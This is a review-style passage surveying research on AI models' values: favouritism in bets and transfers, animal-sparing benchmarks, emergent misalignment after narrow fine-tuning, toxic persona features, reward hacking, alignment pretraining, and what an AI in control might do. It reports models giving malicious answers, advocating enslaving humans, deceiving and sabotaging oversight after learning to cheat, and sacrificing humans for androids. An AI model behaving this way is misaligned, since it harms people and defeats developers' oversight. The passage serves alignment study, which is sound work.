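Betley and colleagues also found other loyalties. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI boom as less likely to collapse when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI. In an exploratory test, models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient. This suggests that preferences can affect effort in some settings, although they made no difference in Zhou and Ackerman's competition. Many of these biases were small, and none of the tests had high real-world stakes.

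### Paying to spare a weaker creature

Models strongly favor humans over other animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave them dilemmas about a sinking boat, in which they could save either one human or several dogs or pigs. They nearly always chose the human, showing a much stronger preference than human adults or children did.

Models' tendency to put humans first is less reliable when an AI's own kind is involved. *ABHBench* (2026) presents dilemmas in which a model plays an android that can sacrifice an android to save a human. Some variants replace the human with crucial intelligence that could save people. Models readily sacrificed the android in two versions but stopped putting humans first in a third version. In its explanation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rejected the idea that androids are only tools without value.

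A powerful AI might treat humans more the way models treat animals than the way assistants treat their users. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured what nine models would give up to avoid killing animals. Each model directed two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or steer around it, which usually took two units of fuel from a tank of about 200. The tractors had more than enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything.

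In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the models that the team would be scored partly on its morality, without defining moral behavior. Five of the six models that reasoned before acting then killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. When the researchers removed all mention of morality, all six killed more than 84%. The models hardly ever hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

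About 22% of the detours used no extra fuel. If that proportion also held when morality wasn't mentioned, a model that killed 84% of the animals must have driven over more than a quarter of those it could have spared without using extra fuel. Even very slight kindness would have saved them. The models were told to treat the work as real, but they may still have thought of the animals as obstacles in a game.

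The models that did spare animals were easily distracted from doing so. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the share of animals killed from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. An AI that had taken over would have nobody to remind it to behave morally, so concern that appears only after a reminder would not protect anyone.

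Other tests can give very different results for the same model. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests whether models booking trips act on concern for animals that nobody has mentioned. It points out that earlier tests score only written answers, so they do not show whether models act on such concern. According to Brazilek and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in the travel test and last in the tractor test among the four models that took both. They think the travel test measures whether a model notices a harm, while their tractor test measures whether it will give something up to avoid one.

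### Models that learn to sound hostile

Hostility to humans has appeared most clearly in models trained to do one narrow task badly. In a 2025 experiment led by Betley, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

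*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect at OpenAI after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

A high score on the researchers' test doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hostile to humanity. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed a wish to harm or control humans, but also if it promoted anything illegal or unethical. They classed ten of the 44 questions as being about health, five as being about seeking power and only three as being about the model's opinion of humans.

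*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) lists misaligned models' answers about what they would do if nobody controlled them. The goals in these answers included dominating human society and managing the user's life by making decisions for them. An AI that pursued either goal could keep people alive without letting them be free. But the same group of models also produced goals such as destroying all digital records, so the answers don't amount to a settled plan for humanity.

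The models may be imitating villains they have read about. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into millions of patterns, or features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. Strengthening one feature, which they called a "toxic persona," made the ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Some models that reasoned before answering described themselves as having a "bad boy persona."

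In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such features. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and 17% to 35% of the models' answers were then misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in one model could raise the rate to 62% without harmful fine-tuning. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the relevant features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

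Models therefore seem to learn the villain character from human writing, but training on text about villains is not enough to make a model behave like one. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. The format or the machine-written style must matter as well as the subject.

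Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning gives the whole model an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal response to each test question was to its response to the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave its most evil answers to the questions most similar to those examples. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the average correlation between a question's distance from the training examples and the evilness of the answer was −0.73. Models instructed to act evil showed no such pattern.

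These findings are easier to reconcile than the papers' explanations suggest, because fine-tuning could strengthen villainous features mainly on questions that resemble the training examples. Whether or not it does, a model that is malicious on some subjects but not others is poor evidence of a general wish to harm people.

The models don't describe themselves consistently either. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports called themselves misaligned. Models trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice called themselves aligned, although they gave harmful answers about as often.

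*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) tested this further by asking models 175 clear questions, each 20 times, and counting the incompatible positions they took on each question. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged slightly more than one. The model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another model, trained on harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, often claimed to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked, "Who am I?"

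An AI that could not maintain a consistent identity would struggle to carry out a plan for humanity. But this problem may come from narrow fine-tuning and not affect hostile models in general. The insecure-code model had also become worse at mathematics. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples of an evil character produced stronger and more consistent misalignment than fine-tuning on wrong advice, while leaving the model's general abilities intact. Someone may therefore be able to train a model to be a coherent villain, and an AI in control of Earth could do terrible things even if it had only learned to act like one.

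### Hostility that nobody trained for

Developers are unlikely to reward bad medical advice, but they might accidentally reward cheating. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

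*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a more worrying result that researchers at Anthropic got in November 2025, when emergent misalignment arose under realistic conditions. Standard safety training then made the model behave well in ordinary conversation but not when it completed tasks on its own. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behavior.

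The last finding suggests that a model learns something about its own character from how its training data describe its behavior. Cheating is dangerous partly because human writing associates it with bad characters. Deception and sabotage would help an AI escape control, but they are weak evidence of how it would treat people afterward, because a paperclip maximizer would have as much reason to deceive its developers as an AI that hated them would.

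### Stories about AI in the training data

If models learn characters from text, then text about AI might teach them how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, that described AIs behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in difficult situations.

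The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions about situations involving deception, power and attempts to shut an AI down. Each question offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The questions were in two groups, and the extra documents covered only the situations in the first.

| Text the model learned from | Misaligned choices, situations in the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
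|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

*Results from Tice and colleagues, before the models' training as assistants.*

Ordinary writing about AI made the models choose worse actions, but examples of AIs behaving well had a much larger effect than examples of AIs behaving badly. The bad examples made no difference in situations they didn't cover. The good examples still helped after all four models had gone through the same assistant training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories about bad AIs also ended up doing better than the one trained on ordinary text.

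This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to make AIs kinder through training, but it isn't yet evidence of kindness. Most of the questions were about whether an AI would stay under human control, and a model could make the right choices without caring what happened to people. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant would act, so the models may only have learned to play a better-behaved character.

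The researchers also generated about 15 million documents to get this result, so a few essays about sparing humanity would probably have little effect of this kind. But Matolcsi's essay might still persuade an AI that followed its argument.

### From these models to an AI in control

Most of these experiments can detect only preferences far stronger than the ones that might decide humanity's fate. In *HarvestBench*, sparing an animal usually took about 1% of a full tank, except when the detour used no extra fuel. A model that wouldn't give up that much for an animal might still give up one part in 5 billion, Ord's figure for the loss from a year's delay, to spare humanity. But a faint wish to hurt people would be just as hard to detect, and an AI with a galaxy's worth of spare resources could act on that too.

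An AI that had taken over could also spend a long time deciding what it wanted. Ajayi and colleagues found that models already become more consistent when they reason first, but a model that puts humans ahead of androids in one dilemma and not in another could resolve the conflict in favor of either group. None of these experiments let a model reflect for the equivalent of years, revise its own goals, and then act on them with nobody able to stop it.

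Further training could change a model's preferences before it is able to take over. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, so a hostile manner can be very easy to train away. Kindness might be just as easy to remove, and a system capable of taking over the world might have been through far more training that penalized kindness than any model in these experiments.

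Behavior under supervision is also weak evidence of how a model would behave without it. The Anthropic model that behaved well in conversation behaved badly on longer tasks, even though people controlled both settings. A takeover would be a much larger change than a switch from one kind of work to another. A more informative experiment would offer a model a tiny advantage for overriding what people wanted, without mentioning morality, and test whether longer thinking made the model more or less willing to accept.
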